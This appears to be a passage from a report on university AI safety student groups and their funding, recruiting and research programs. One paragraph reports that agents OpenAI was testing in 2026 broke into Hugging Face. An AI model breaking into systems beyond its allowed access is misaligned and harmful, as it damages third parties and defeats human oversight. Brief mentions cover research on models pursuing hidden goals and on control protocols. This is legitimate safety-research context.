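Berkeley's students had an unusually well-placed faculty advisor in Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). With his support, BASIS could offer Berkeley participants research credit. Russell (2023) described CHAI in *Progress Report* as a hub for technical AI safety research inside the university's main AI laboratory. CHAI researchers supervised two of the first SPAR projects.

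Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students concerned about AI's risks to society, draws people from well beyond computer science, including criminal law, biostatistics, and ancient Greek and Roman studies. A student with a policy question has a good chance of finding a professor at Berkeley who takes it seriously.

Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* lists three faculty directors, two of whom are primarily professors of aeronautics and astronautics, a field where engineers have long had to show that an automated system will behave safely before anyone relies on it. This work is valuable and overlaps with alignment, but a student worried about a superintelligent AI might not see it as the same subject.

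The two traditions overlap. A $153,820 Open Philanthropy grant listed by Good Ventures supported one director, Clark Barrett, in alignment research with a Stanford student. Another director, Mykel Kochenderfer, advised Mukobi, but this connection did not get Mukobi a paid position. When he asked about research assistantships, he learned that they usually went to top doctoral students, and he applied to assist with ten classes without receiving an offer.

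Mukobi told the Post that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty members were studying alignment. By 2024 he was preparing to start a doctorate at Berkeley under Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song.

The two groups could call on many of the same people outside their universities. They held a joint weekend retreat in Berkeley, where safety researchers gave talks and answered students' questions. The students' contact with the industry was mostly through the nonprofits around it. Of the 12 supervisors listed in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, three worked at FAR AI and one at Redwood Research, both nonprofits, while only Hatfield-Dodds worked at a company building leading AI models.

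Four more supervisors had come from institutions in Germany, the Netherlands and Scotland through SERI MATS, a program of talks and mentoring. According to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*, the program connects promising researchers with Berkeley's alignment community and provides housing and travel. Stanford EA members had helped start MATS, so Stanford students had indirectly brought in a third of Berkeley's first SPAR supervisors.

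### The Washington Post article

The Post's article began with a class on preventing human extinction. Paul Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, helped develop it in 2018 with the epidemiologist Steve Luby. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Some worried more that AI might become as smart as people and destroy humanity.

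The article then traced Mukobi's path from animal welfare to EA and AI safety, and quoted the September 2022 email in which he advertised the seminar without mentioning EA. He told students that failure might mean human extinction, so they knew what the course was about. They may not have known that EA had shaped it, which could make the omission look like concealment. SAIA later stopped giving away *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known book on AI risk, after a racist message he had written decades earlier became public.

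The Post also reported that Open Philanthropy had given Luby and Edwards over $1.5 million to launch SERI and had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against rogue AI. It said student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and groups up to $100,000 for expenses.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied publicly that the half-billion figure was accurate only if it covered eight years of AI spending and included all the foundation's work on EA and existential risk. Less than 5% of that had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was for someone working full-time in an expensive city, perhaps during a gap year. Nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000, and one typical American group spent about $7,500, mostly on food, books and an annual retreat.

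The foundation's later pay scale supports the reply. At $27 an hour, an undergraduate working 15 hours a week for a 30-week academic year would earn about $12,000. The $80,000 that the Post reported was a real maximum, but a reader could easily have thought that student leaders commonly earned that much. Even so, 5% of half a billion dollars is $25 million, and few other student clubs have a donor on that scale.

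Edwards had a different worry, about how the field checks its ideas. Authors post drafts on shared forums and revise them after reading the comments, a process he thought lacked the precision of expert review. He described "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". This was a fair criticism of much of what the groups read, but less fair of what their members later wrote. Three of Mukobi's papers passed review that year for workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Workshop review is usually lighter than review for the main conference, but it involves people from outside the forums.

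### Present harms and speculative risks

Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, made the sharpest criticism in the article: "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argued that the safety movement had drawn attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms deciding who gets a mortgage and systems being trained on artists' work without payment.

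Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, agreed that algorithmic racism deserved a strong response. But he said that both it and the larger risks came from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He added that the foundation had focused on the larger risks partly because others neglected them as too speculative. It had also worked on pandemics before the coronavirus, when that danger seemed theoretical to many people.

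Some harms do share a common root. If a bank wants fair lending decisions and its AI makes biased ones, the system is not doing what the bank wanted, and better ways of testing and correcting AI could help. But a company that trains a model on artists' pictures without paying them is getting what it intended, as is a government that uses AI to watch its citizens. Technical alignment would not solve those problems and might make the systems more useful to the people causing them.

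Levine's point about neglect is stronger, at least for 2016, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritize these risks, but it has weakened as the subject has become popular. A foundation that chooses causes because they are neglected should check from time to time whether they still are.

The Post had little evidence on whether the student groups take people away from work on present harms. Mukobi had moved to AI safety from animal welfare, not from work on those harms. One of the first SPAR projects was about detecting misinformation, a harm that had worried Edwards from the start. Better evidence would come from asking members what they would have worked on otherwise. If most said finance or ordinary software jobs, the groups would have drawn few people away from AI ethics.

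Attention can still shift without anyone changing jobs, because universities hold a limited number of public events and newspapers have limited space for stories about AI. The Open Philanthropy employee compared the dispute to climate change, where concern about future sea levels does not distract people from today's storms. The comparison works when one policy addresses both problems, as cutting emissions does. It works less well for AI, because a rule on paying artists and a test for dangerous capabilities are separate policies that compete for lawmakers' time.

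The skeptical side of this argument became weaker in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In 2023, the Post could reasonably describe the students' main concern as "purely hypothetical", and Edwards dismissed the idea that AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, saying there would be too many "humans in the loop" for 20 or 30 years. The break-in was far from human extinction, but it gives people good reason to doubt that human oversight will reliably stop an AI system from doing damage.

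The break-in does not refute Gebru's complaint, because a danger can be real and still receive too large a share of attention, and the incident has no bearing on how fairly an algorithm awards mortgages. The break-in also makes present and future harms harder to separate, since it has already damaged Hugging Face. Someone who cares mainly about corporate accountability could raise it as easily as someone who fears extinction.

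### A group with different concerns

Stanford Critical AI began in March 2026 with a grant from the university's McCoy Family Center for Ethics. Its members study how AI changes power, ethics and governance. They meet on campus to read, argue and write together, much as an AI safety reading group might, but on different subjects. The founders' research includes surveillance, bias against marginalized communities, and AI for languages such as Quechua that have little training data.

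Critical AI is a mixed community rather than an undergraduate club. Its seven founders include two postdoctoral fellows and a doctoral candidate, with backgrounds in computer science, law, biology and sociology. Its eight faculty advisors include the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the political theorist Rob Reich. SAIA had started out wary of skeptical professors, whereas Critical AI began with advisors from communication, computer science, the humanities and several other fields.

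Its launch, four years after SAIA began, shows that students and researchers with these concerns could get university money and senior support at Stanford, but not how many others would have joined such a group earlier if AI safety had been less prominent. SAIA's mission begins with getting students into influential careers, whereas Critical AI emphasizes inquiry and building alternatives.

Governance is the most obvious subject for SAIA and Critical AI to work on together. Most organizers polled in 2024 supported working with AI ethics clubs, but the two groups do not appear to have announced any joint events.

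## Georgia Tech and later US groups: growth away from the first campuses

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published figures from 2022, 2024–25 and 2025–26, so its growth is easier to follow than the Harvard and MIT groups' growth. It is also a more realistic model for most organizers. Georgia Tech has a strong computer science school, but it is in Atlanta, far from the AI companies and safety nonprofits around San Francisco. Students run the whole group, and a few professors advise them.

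### The 2022 pilot

Georgia Tech's EA group ran a reading course from February to April 2022 for 33 people, nearly all of them new to the group. The organizers advertised mainly through university mailing lists and offered a free copy of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on AI risk, to anyone who filled out a one-minute form. By the organizers' count, about 15 participants then planned to work in AI safety.

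That is 45% of the class, a remarkable result if one spring's reading produced it. But some participants already knew the subject from EA or from Robert Miles's YouTube videos, and may have arrived with the plan. Stating a plan to work in AI safety also does not commit a student to anything. There seems to be no follow-up on the 15, and the group's later experience suggests that many would have dropped the plan.

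### How most members can be fellows when few fellows become members

By 2024–25 the separate AI safety group was running the course as six weekly 90-minute meetings. The group received over 160 applications and hosted 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 fellows in total, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. Under 20% of fellows became engaged members, so the year's courses produced at most about 19 to 25 of them. But over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had been fellows.

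The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of fellows and the other a share of members. Suppose 112 students take the course and 20 of them (18%) stay. If two more people join some other way, the group has 22 engaged members, 91% of whom are former fellows. The real membership could be larger, since it also includes people who took the course in earlier years.

The 90% figure partly reflects how the group was organized. Fellows could apply to its research programs after the course, and each semester the organizers invited promising graduates to join them. When a course is the main way into a group, most members will have taken it, including any who would have joined without it.

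A weekend event may have been a more efficient way to find engaged members. Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* describes a track on testing AI systems that the group ran at the university's main AI hackathon. About half of the people who submitted a project to the track went on to take the course or become engaged members. They were probably more interested than the average applicant to begin with, since they had chosen the safety track and finished a project. The organizers found that hackathons took a lot of work, and thought they might work best for a specialized audience such as doctoral students in machine learning.

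### Who took the courses in 2025–26

The group received 359 applications in 2025–26 and accepted about 169 people, but much of this growth came from a policy course. The technical course had about 126 places, within the previous year's range of 96 to 128, although applications for it had risen by nearly half. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* breaks the applicants down by level of study. The table combines both courses and both semesters.

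| Applicants | Applied | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 151 | 70 | 46% |
| Master's students | 99 | 52 | 53% |
| Doctoral students | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| Non-students | 73 | 27 | 37% |
| Total | 359 | 169 | 47% |

In 2025 the organizers decided to put more effort into graduate students, who could contribute sooner than undergraduates. The technical course's acceptance rates fit this plan. In the fall, when places were scarce, it accepted 27% of undergraduates and 48% of everyone else. In the spring it had more room, and the gap almost disappeared. The fall gap may instead reflect stronger applications from graduate students.

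The result is still surprising, because the organizers polled in 2024 were so sure that graduate students were hard to attract. Georgia Tech has an unusual source of graduate students, its online master's program in computer science. The program has over 10,000 graduates and had invited the group's organizers to speak at its annual conference. About 75 of the year's fellows took part online. If many of them came from that program, other universities will find the group's numbers hard to match.

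Doctoral students were much rarer than master's students. A reading group for graduate students typically drew about eight people, five of them regulars, and led to one research project. That may be a good result for the effort, but eight people are a small share of the researchers at a university this size.

The organizers estimated that the group had 50 to 100 active members in July 2026. If under 20% of fellows stayed engaged, as before, the 2025–26 fellows would account for at most 33 of these members, and two years of fellows would account for fewer than 60. Either a larger share of fellows now stays, or the organizers define "active" more broadly than "engaged".

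### The shortage of research mentors

Students who finish the course and want to do research need a supervisor. In 2025 the organizers wrote that no professor at Georgia Tech had been actively interested in AI safety, and that SPAR, which they had helped build, filled up quickly. Until then, most of the members who did research were organizers.

They addressed this by splitting the mentor's job between a professor, who would act as mentor, and an experienced organizer, who would serve as research manager. A professor who knows machine learning but has little time for undergraduates might agree to mentor on those terms. More than 30 students responded to a call for researchers in April 2025, and six projects were under way that summer.

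A year later the organizers said they still had not solved this problem. They had suggested project ideas, sorted fellows into teams and mentored the teams themselves. Of six such projects, they expected two to produce something publishable, and both had taken far too long. (These may not be the six projects from summer 2025, which professors mentored.) Both participants and organizers said they lacked time. The organizers also blamed the way people joined, which made it easy to say yes and then do very little.

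The organizers tried asking fellows for more initiative. Fellows would look through SPAR's list of projects, pick a few mentors, propose ideas that built on their work and spend a week or two on a short piece of research. The organizers offered to help fellows approach a mentor afterwards. No fellow went on to pursue a project independently.

The group let people who were not very committed join its team projects, while its research sprints required more work than anyone was willing to do. As a compromise, it could set a short trial task and promise a mentor to everyone who completes it. It already chooses its organizers in a similar way, with a two-week work trial that shows who replies promptly and finishes things. But the group lacks mentors, and it would need some in reserve to keep that promise.

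The organizers wonder whether the problem is worth solving, because anyone who contributes to AI safety will eventually have to act without prompting. They have a point, but a second-year student who has never written to a professor may be inexperienced rather than passive, and a test of initiative in the first semester will exclude both kinds of student.

They made more progress with professors. Organizers met about eight new ones individually, which led to several projects, including a collaboration with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Another project studies AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, in the same way. Khire's protein research may be part of that project, in which case his work was closer to AI safety than the university's profile suggested. At least six faculty members have said they would contribute to a research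 center for AI safety, and the dean of the College of Computing has given the idea a go-ahead. These promises are only verbal, but a year earlier the organizers had none to report.

Policy work also helped the organizers meet senior faculty. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day exercise in which professors played governments and AI companies during an escalating crisis. The organizers found it was one of the few events senior faculty would attend, even though some thought the scenario ridiculous.

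Georgia Tech's news office credits members with 13 papers at leading conferences over two years. Given the trouble with projects for new fellows, most of these papers probably came from organizers and doctoral students who already knew how to do research. Joining the course probably won't lead to a paper for a new member.

### The argument with a Chicago organizer

In a comment on *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an organizer at the University of Chicago reported that using experienced organizers as research managers had worked well there. Projects usually still needed an outside mentor, but the mentor did not have to spend much time on them.

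The Chicago organizer also thought that giving students their first research experience is one of the most valuable things a group can do. A strong first-year student who has never done research is unlikely to get into SPAR, but can get that experience from the local group. This might qualify the student for a job at a safety organization about a year sooner, though the whole process would still take three years or more.

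That is too slow if AI becomes extremely powerful in the next year or two. The organizer answered that student groups have much more influence if they have five years or longer, so they should plan for that case. The organizer admitted to thinking short timelines less likely than most organizers do, and to perhaps looking for arguments that supported this view. Three Chicago students had dropped out, which the organizer took as a sign that the people most serious about short timelines tend not to stay for a degree.

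Georgia Tech's organizers agreed that a first research experience was valuable but wanted to reserve it for the best people and put them on strong teams. They also doubted that many students needed one, since fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who sought research with the group had no previous exposure to technical research. They argued that a first publication in AI safety mattered more because it could greatly shorten the time to a full-time job.

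The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it counts only students who came forward, and those with no experience may assume that a research program is not for them. To learn whether such students exist, the group would have to advertise places for them and see who applied.

The disagreement also affects how to judge Georgia Tech's projects. If the aim is publication, two out of six is a poor result. On the Chicago view, the other four could still have been worthwhile if they taught beginners how research works, although students who stopped turning up would not have learned much. The best evidence for that view would be how many beginners went on to a second project, but the Chicago organizer gave no figures for this.

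### What the organizers changed

In July 2026 the Georgia Tech organizers described individual conversations as probably the most underused tool a group has. The leaders hold about four a week with new people, and each new organizer has a short regular meeting with an experienced one. They argue that a student considering a different career has particular doubts that a lecture is unlikely to address.

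They support this with three cases. In one, Parv Mahajan had dinner with the group's co-director, became an organizer within about a week and is now chief of staff at METR. The cases are encouraging, but at four conversations a week the leaders would hold about 120 in a 30-week academic year, and the dinner took place before the year under review, so the three successes may have come from a few hundred conversations. That could still be worthwhile, since a half-hour talk takes little time compared with a hackathon.

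The organizers also plan to spend less of the course on technical papers and more on why AI safety matters. Harvard and MIT's organizers, who had lost a similar share of their fellows, considered the opposite change in 2022, so the dropout rate alone is a poor guide to choosing readings. Audiences at Georgia Tech's talks also struggled to follow speakers who explained their own papers, which is some evidence for its planned change.

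Some of the advice is about basic competence. A typo on a poster or a meeting without the promised food can put off a student who is comparing the group with a prestigious internship. The organizers now recommend inviting speakers two or three months ahead and settling the arrangements six weeks ahead.

### Wisconsin and Boston University

In *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, Chin and Rodskog name the groups at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Boston University as strong ones "outside the highest echelon" of universities. They give no criteria, and one of their advisers used to direct the Wisconsin group, so this is not an independent ranking.

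The Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative (WAISI) started in spring 2023. Its founder, Ben Hayum, told PBS Wisconsin in *Professors, students tackle generative AI at UW-Madison* that he and his friends wanted a system that could help students "year after year". Madison is the state capital, and state legislators attended a symposium that WAISI held with the university's computing school in February 2026. Over 150 people attended, and speakers came from MIT and Brown, according to Robey's *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI*. The organizers had room for 300 and gave graduate students priority, according to UW–Madison's *AI Meets Society (AIMS) Symposium*.

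The one-day event doesn't show much about weekly attendance, but it does show that a school of the university was willing to associate itself publicly with the group. WAISI's leaders have also found mentors on campus. UW–Madison's *Anderson, William* lists a director of the group who worked in two professors' labs and spent the summer of 2025 at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. He also compared AI safety measures to seatbelts and brakes when he spoke to local business leaders at a lunch covered in IB Madison's *Keeping a close eye on AI*.

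AI Safety & Alignment at Boston University has different advantages, including its location just across the river from MIT. Boston University students can apply to join MIT AI Alignment once they have taken an introductory course or gained similar experience, so the organizers can concentrate on teaching beginners and leave some of the later training to MIT's group. The Boston University group's *Towards Superintelligence, Alignment, and Safety* advertised four programs across technical and policy tracks and an opening dinner, for which the event page lists 62 attendees. Tufts, also near Boston, has had a group since spring 2025. Its first technical director writes in *A TAIS* that it taught 12 students that fall and then expanded the course because of demand.

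Neither Wisconsin nor Boston University shows how a group would do at an ordinary university with no help nearby. Wisconsin is a major research university with a large computing school, and Boston University is within a few miles of two of the best-funded groups in the country. Purdue, a large public university in a small Indiana city, might be a closer test. Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Club* (2026) advertises weekly socials and separate general, policy and technical programs, but we would need attendance figures to tell how well they work.

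A selective university is clearly not enough to sustain a group. The University of Pennsylvania admits very few applicants, yet a student there had to appeal for help to restart AI safety activity in August 2026. A committed organizer isn't always enough either. At the University of British Columbia in Canada, a facilitator who thought AI had at least a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade was surprised that the course hardly seemed to change anyone's career plans. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* suggests that jobs in the field felt out of reach, partly because the group had no successful alumni to point to, and that the group lacked institutional support. These are the facilitator's guesses, and some participants may just have found the arguments unconvincing. But Georgia Tech can now tell new students about more than 15 members who won paid fellowships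 or jobs in a single year, while a group in its first semester has no such record.

Recruiting a founder from outside can be difficult too. In *Help re-start AI safety at UPenn*, Hazem (2026) thanked the Seeding Initiative for pushing the Pennsylvania students to begin. In the comments, Hazem described looking for people to start EA groups at four other colleges around Philadelphia and finding nobody. One of the four was Swarthmore, where the Seeding Initiative now hopes to find a founder for an AI safety group. The initiative may have more success because AI safety is so often in the news.

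## Oxford, Cambridge and London: the British groups

Oxford and Cambridge have each had an AI safety group since 2022. Students still lead the Oxford group, while the Cambridge group has salaried directors and runs MARS, a research program that advertises as far away as Florida. Student groups in London are much harder to find, even though the city is home to Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI.

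### How Oxford's group began

In January 2022, Oxford students founded the OxAI Safety Hub to get more technical people into AI safety research. They set it up inside OxAI, a student AI society, whereas Stanford's organizers had to move their AI events out of an EA group.

By that summer, the founders thought they had been right to advertise to people interested in AI. Doing so had reached a much larger technical audience than earlier advertising to people interested in EA. Their nine talks drew between 24 and 73 people each, and 65 people signed up for AGI Safety Fundamentals. In their surveys, an average of 69% of the audience at the talks had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They gave no figures for the earlier EA events, so it is hard to tell how big the improvement was. One drawback they noticed was that a group for people already interested in AI attracted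 a narrower range of opinion.

The Hub's "Labs" were student research projects that took only about an hour of an expert's time each week, and Oxford had AI safety researchers to ask. The founders later added a note saying that they no longer endorsed everything they had written and had changed their objectives significantly, so their account is more a set of first impressions than settled advice.

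In summer 2024, OxAI's Safety and Governance team left to become the independent Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). It calls itself both an organization and a society, so its legal form is unclear. In early 2026 its president was a master's student in economics, and the committee also included a doctoral student and a recent graduate in computer science. OAISI also had a programme manager whose biography mentions no course at Oxford, so the group may have at least one employee.

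OAISI runs dinners, reading groups and project evenings, as well as ARBOx, a machine learning bootcamp focused on safety. It scheduled the second ARBOx for two weeks in June and July 2025, after the summer term. Committee members also offer one-to-one conversations about AI safety and how to get involved.

### A year in charge at Oxford

In 2025 a former leader of the Oxford group described what had gone wrong during a year in charge. The writer warned that others who had helped run the group, none of whom had checked the account, might disagree with it completely. The account also contains no attendance figures. It is still useful because few organizers admit so openly that they disliked much of the job, and other groups could easily make the same mistakes.

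The group planned to bring people in with talks and socials. Those who became interested would then join reading groups and research labs. Finally, the group would help them get into AI safety careers faster by teaching them more about the field or improving their research skills.

The leader wanted all of this to appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists. Students in these fields are likely to need different readings, speakers and projects, so each new audience adds work. The leader concluded that the group had done a mediocre job for many audiences when it could have done an excellent job for one.

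The team had too little time to run a broad, welcoming group, though the leader still found the ideal attractive. A larger team, or one that enjoyed the work more, might have managed it. OAISI has stayed fairly broad, with programs in both technical work and governance. Its president in early 2026 particularly invited people from policy or less technical backgrounds to get in touch. OAISI's breadth does not show that the leader was wrong, because OAISI may have had more help.

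Talks seemed especially hard to justify because they took a lot of effort to organize and most of the highly engaged participants were very happy to come to socials without them. The leader was slow to cut the series, partly because the group had already put so much work into it and had never decided what result would lead it to end the series.

The leader would now hold two or three talks and then switch to socials. One talk would not be enough, because Oxford students have a packed first term and often miss events in its first two weeks. Teaching terms last only eight weeks, so a group that waits for everyone to settle in loses a quarter of the term.

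This seems more sensible than dropping talks. The people who preferred plain socials were already regulars, while an introductory talk is mainly for newcomers. The founders of the 2022 group thought that much of the value of their talks came from the friendly socials afterwards. But at least two students who had never heard of AI safety before coming to the group's events went on to a bootcamp at Redwood Research that summer. A social for people who already know one another might not have attracted them.

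Managing other students was also awkward, because they were the leader's equals, had their own degrees to finish and had not agreed to have a boss. They took over projects that excited them and often did excellent work, but nobody wanted to put up posters, set up rooms, keep attendance lists or write to the university. The leader was reluctant to assign these jobs and ended up doing many of them. A list of recurring tasks, shared out fairly at the start of the year, would have helped.

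The difficulty arose partly because the group had recruited students who wanted to do research, which they found more interesting and prestigious than organizing. The leader took the job mainly because nobody else seemed willing, and described the eventual handover to a successor as successful but very lucky.

The leader had also copied the previous year's plan, assuming smarter people had already worked out what to do. The leader enjoyed reading groups, working sessions and research sprints but found logistics, talks and introductory socials stressful. The account therefore advises organizers to plan around what their team does well. This should make the work more bearable, but a team of researchers might then run reading groups for one another and neglect the events that bring in newcomers.

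### The staffed hub at Cambridge

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) began in September 2022, the year after Cambridge's EA group first ran AGI Safety Fundamentals. Erlebach was its only full-time organizer until the following summer (Erlebach, 2023). During that time it ran introductory reading groups, supervised research projects and two machine learning bootcamps. When she stepped down, she advertised for one or more people to take over and told them to apply to Open Philanthropy for funding.

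CAISH has kept its name but added staff. In early 2025 it had the equivalent of two full-time employees and wanted a third. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* (2025) listed a salary of roughly £45,000 to £56,000 a year. The employer was Meridian Impact CIC, according to Harrison (2025), then a co-director of CAISH. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit the public. Meridian also provides CAISH's office and helps with administration.

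Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* records a grant of £164,884 to CAISH for events, programs, salaries and other expenses. At the 2025 rates, that would pay about three people for a year, with little or nothing left for events.

CAISH still has a student committee and is listed with the Cambridge students' union. One engineering student led the committee for "a couple years", according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), a list of participants in an AI safety research fellowship. So CAISH is a staffed organization with a student group inside it, somewhat like the arrangement at Harvard and MIT but under one name.

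The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's students' union listing includes paper discussions, social events and a six-week course called AI Safety Fast-Track. The group nominally covers policy as well as technical work, although its mission statement emphasizes technical research. Members get priority for desks in the Meridian office and an invitation to a winter weekend of research discussion. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2025) told applicants for a programme manager's job that, by mid-2025, more than 100 people working on AI safety, biosecurity and related problems shared the building.

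CAISH also works with people who are well past an introductory course. In April 2025 the group and Meridian planned a one-week program to help researchers turn their ideas into proposals that a funder might accept. The program was aimed at people who had completed a program such as MATS or MARS but did not know how to move on to full-time research (Meridian Cambridge, 2025).

### MARS, Cambridge's research program

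MARS originally stood for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students. By 2026 CAISH was calling it Mentorship for Alignment Researchers, a better fit because professionals could already join in 2025. Participants spend a week together in person, then work remotely and part-time for two or three months. Its format is closest to that of Kairos's SPAR, which has no in-person week. CAISH's organizers say mentors and participants have generally liked the week because it gives projects momentum.

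For the round that began in January 2025, Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0* required technical applicants to have a strong foundation in programming and some background in machine learning, and governance applicants to write and analyze well. It encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every requirement, including promising undergraduates with no research experience.

Selection has two stages. Applicants fill in a general form, and some also take a coding test or complete a written assignment. Those who pass then apply to individual mentors, who may set more tasks or hold interviews. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* (2025) warned that this could take up to two hours per mentor. Mentors decide whom to take, and in 2025 the Hub told them to feel free to withdraw if they found no great collaborators. Letting mentors choose probably makes for better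 teams, but it must favor applicants who can already impress a researcher, regardless of what the general form says about potential.

Participants work unpaid for eight to 15 or more hours a week. They meet their mentor about once a week and also get help from research managers. In summer 2025 mentors could claim $30 an hour. Eight hours a week for ten weeks is 80 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work, so a team that wants to publish may have to keep working after the program ends.

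Projects vary widely. One in the 2026 round was about whether language models can predict facts about their own neurons. Another, with a mentor from Redwood Research, was about when an AI system that may be unsafe should have to hand a decision to a more trusted one.

Some MARS teams have published at leading machine learning conferences. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), a paper on using knowledge of a model's inner workings to prove how well it performs, credits MARS with bringing some of its authors together. MARS also paid for computing and in-person research sprints. The researchers' own account of what the program contributed is better evidence of its effect than a list of papers by members. But they also said the project would not have been possible without funding from the Alignment Research Center.

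CAISH does not appear to have published a total number of participants. The round that started in July 2026 was at least the fifth. It offered more than 20 projects for teams of two to four, so it had room for at least 40 people and perhaps more than 80. Earlier rounds may have been smaller, so multiplying these figures by five would probably overestimate the total.

It is also unclear how many participants come from Cambridge. In January 2025 CAISH designed MARS mainly for people in Britain and offered each participant £100 towards travel, too little for a flight from the United States. By 2026 it was paying for flights, visas, meals and lodging. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (2026) invited students at the University of Florida, and Purdue's computer science department published a similar invitation. So even if MARS is doing well, that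 may not be much evidence of how many Cambridge students CAISH has helped.

OAISI recommends MARS to Oxford students who already know the basics. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told Oxford mathematicians that the July sprint week would be in Oxford, but it told Purdue students that it would be in Cambridge (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026). Both notices may have been right, since there was a choice of two weeks.

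### Working around British terms

Outside term, students have more time for intensive work. ARBOx runs after the summer term, and CAISH planned its spring 2025 research symposium for the start of the Easter vacation. OAISI encourages students who discover AI safety at the start of the long summer vacation to get in touch, so that it can introduce them to researchers or opportunities before the new academic year. This is a sensible use of the break, although students who need a paid summer job will find it harder to take part.

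Researchers who live nearby take part in events during term. In autumn 2025, Meridian Cambridge listed weekly CAISH socials and a talk by two people from Apollo Research, a London organization that tests whether AI models deceive their users. The talk was about training a model not to pursue hidden goals, and at least 85 people signed up. Guests from Google DeepMind and GovAI, a research center for AI governance, have attended members' meetings.

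Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Membership Application* lists the UK AI Security Institute (under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute), DeepMind, GovAI and Apollo as places where former members now work, but does not include how many went to each. New members may be able to meet someone who has made this move, whereas the University of British Columbia's group had no such person.

### London and the smaller groups

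London's universities had AI safety activities early on, mostly through EA groups. In 2022, Imperial College's EA group held a weekly reading group for 10 to 20 people, mainly master's and doctoral students in computing. It also gave away more than 100 books, and 11 members spent a retreat working on entries for a research competition. A doctoral student who directed the group lectured on long-term AI risk in one of Imperial's courses. The EA group at the London School of Economics (LSE) was also active in AI safety that year.

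It is less clear what has replaced them. The March 2026 directory had no AI safety group based at Imperial, University College London or LSE. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the directory also left out the groups at Bristol and Nottingham. NAISI's *Nottingham’s Student-Run AI Safety Group* names separate organizers for technical and governance work and has a governance syllabus for spring 2026. Adding these two groups to the four in the directory gives Britain at least six.

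London's shared places to work on AI safety mostly serve people who have moved beyond a student group. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that in 2024 the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office, hosted about 16 researchers who were continuing projects they had begun in MATS. CAISH also arranged optional working sessions for MARS teams in London in early 2025. A first-year student who wanted an introduction to AI safety would still need a local group or an online course.

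## ETH Zurich and other universities in continental Europe

AI safety groups in continental Europe are often organized around a city or country as much as a university. The group at ETH Zurich welcomes anyone in the Zurich area. In France, students from four elite schools founded an organization that worked nationally from the start. The Netherlands has groups in several cities, including Groningen, Delft, Amsterdam and Eindhoven, and some Dutch organizers have tried to create a national body to support them.

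### Zurich and Lausanne

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) began as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment (ZAIA) and has organized talks, courses and social events since 2022. This history comes entirely from the group's advertisements, which do not name the founders or give the date of the first reading group. The group probably changed its name in summer 2025. The page for *AI Futures Unplugged*, a summer meetup with 57 listed attendees, still has the old name, and the AI Futures events were still recent in September 2025.

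The group's introductory course is a six-week version of AGI Safety Fundamentals. *AI Safety Intro Evening* lists 53 attendees for one introductory evening in ETH's main building, where the organizers described themselves as "a group of students". People who have finished the course can join a technical reading group. ZAIS recommends some machine learning experience for it, because participants are expected to know the main terms. In March 2026 the calendar consisted mostly of this reading group, open meetups and talks on subjects such as the economics of very advanced AI.

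Volunteers did all of this work until at least autumn 2025, when ZAIS began looking for a director before it had the money to pay one. By early 2026 it had seven volunteers and funding for a full-time director for 14 months from May, at 75,000 Swiss francs a year. The last stage of hiring was a one-hour call with the group's main funder, which the job advertisement does not name. The funder so had some say in who would lead the group, much as Open Philanthropy did when it assessed organizers itself.

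The director's job was to give career advice to students at ETH and the University of Zurich and to experienced staff at companies such as Google, IBM and Microsoft. With a paid director and many professionals to serve, ZAIS is becoming a city organization that includes students, as the Cambridge hub did. It still benefits from its student side. ZAIS held a one-day conference at ETH on 27 September 2025, and because the organizers had a recognized student organization at the university, they got the rooms mostly free and could book them before the grant came through.

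That conference, the Zurich AI Safety Day, was a joint project with BlueDot Impact, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for it. More than 350 people applied and over 200 came. The organizers advertised it as an AI safety event because they thought an EA label would attract fewer people who already worked in AI. They aimed for 40% newcomers to the field and got 36.5%. They also invited journalists and politicians, none of whom took part.

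*Learnings from the Zurich AI Safety Day* reports that 80% of attendees decided on concrete next steps as a result of the event. That figure must come from the 85 people who filled in the feedback form. The response rate was 34%, so about 250 people could have answered. The true share was probably between about 27%, which assumes that nobody else made plans, and 80%.

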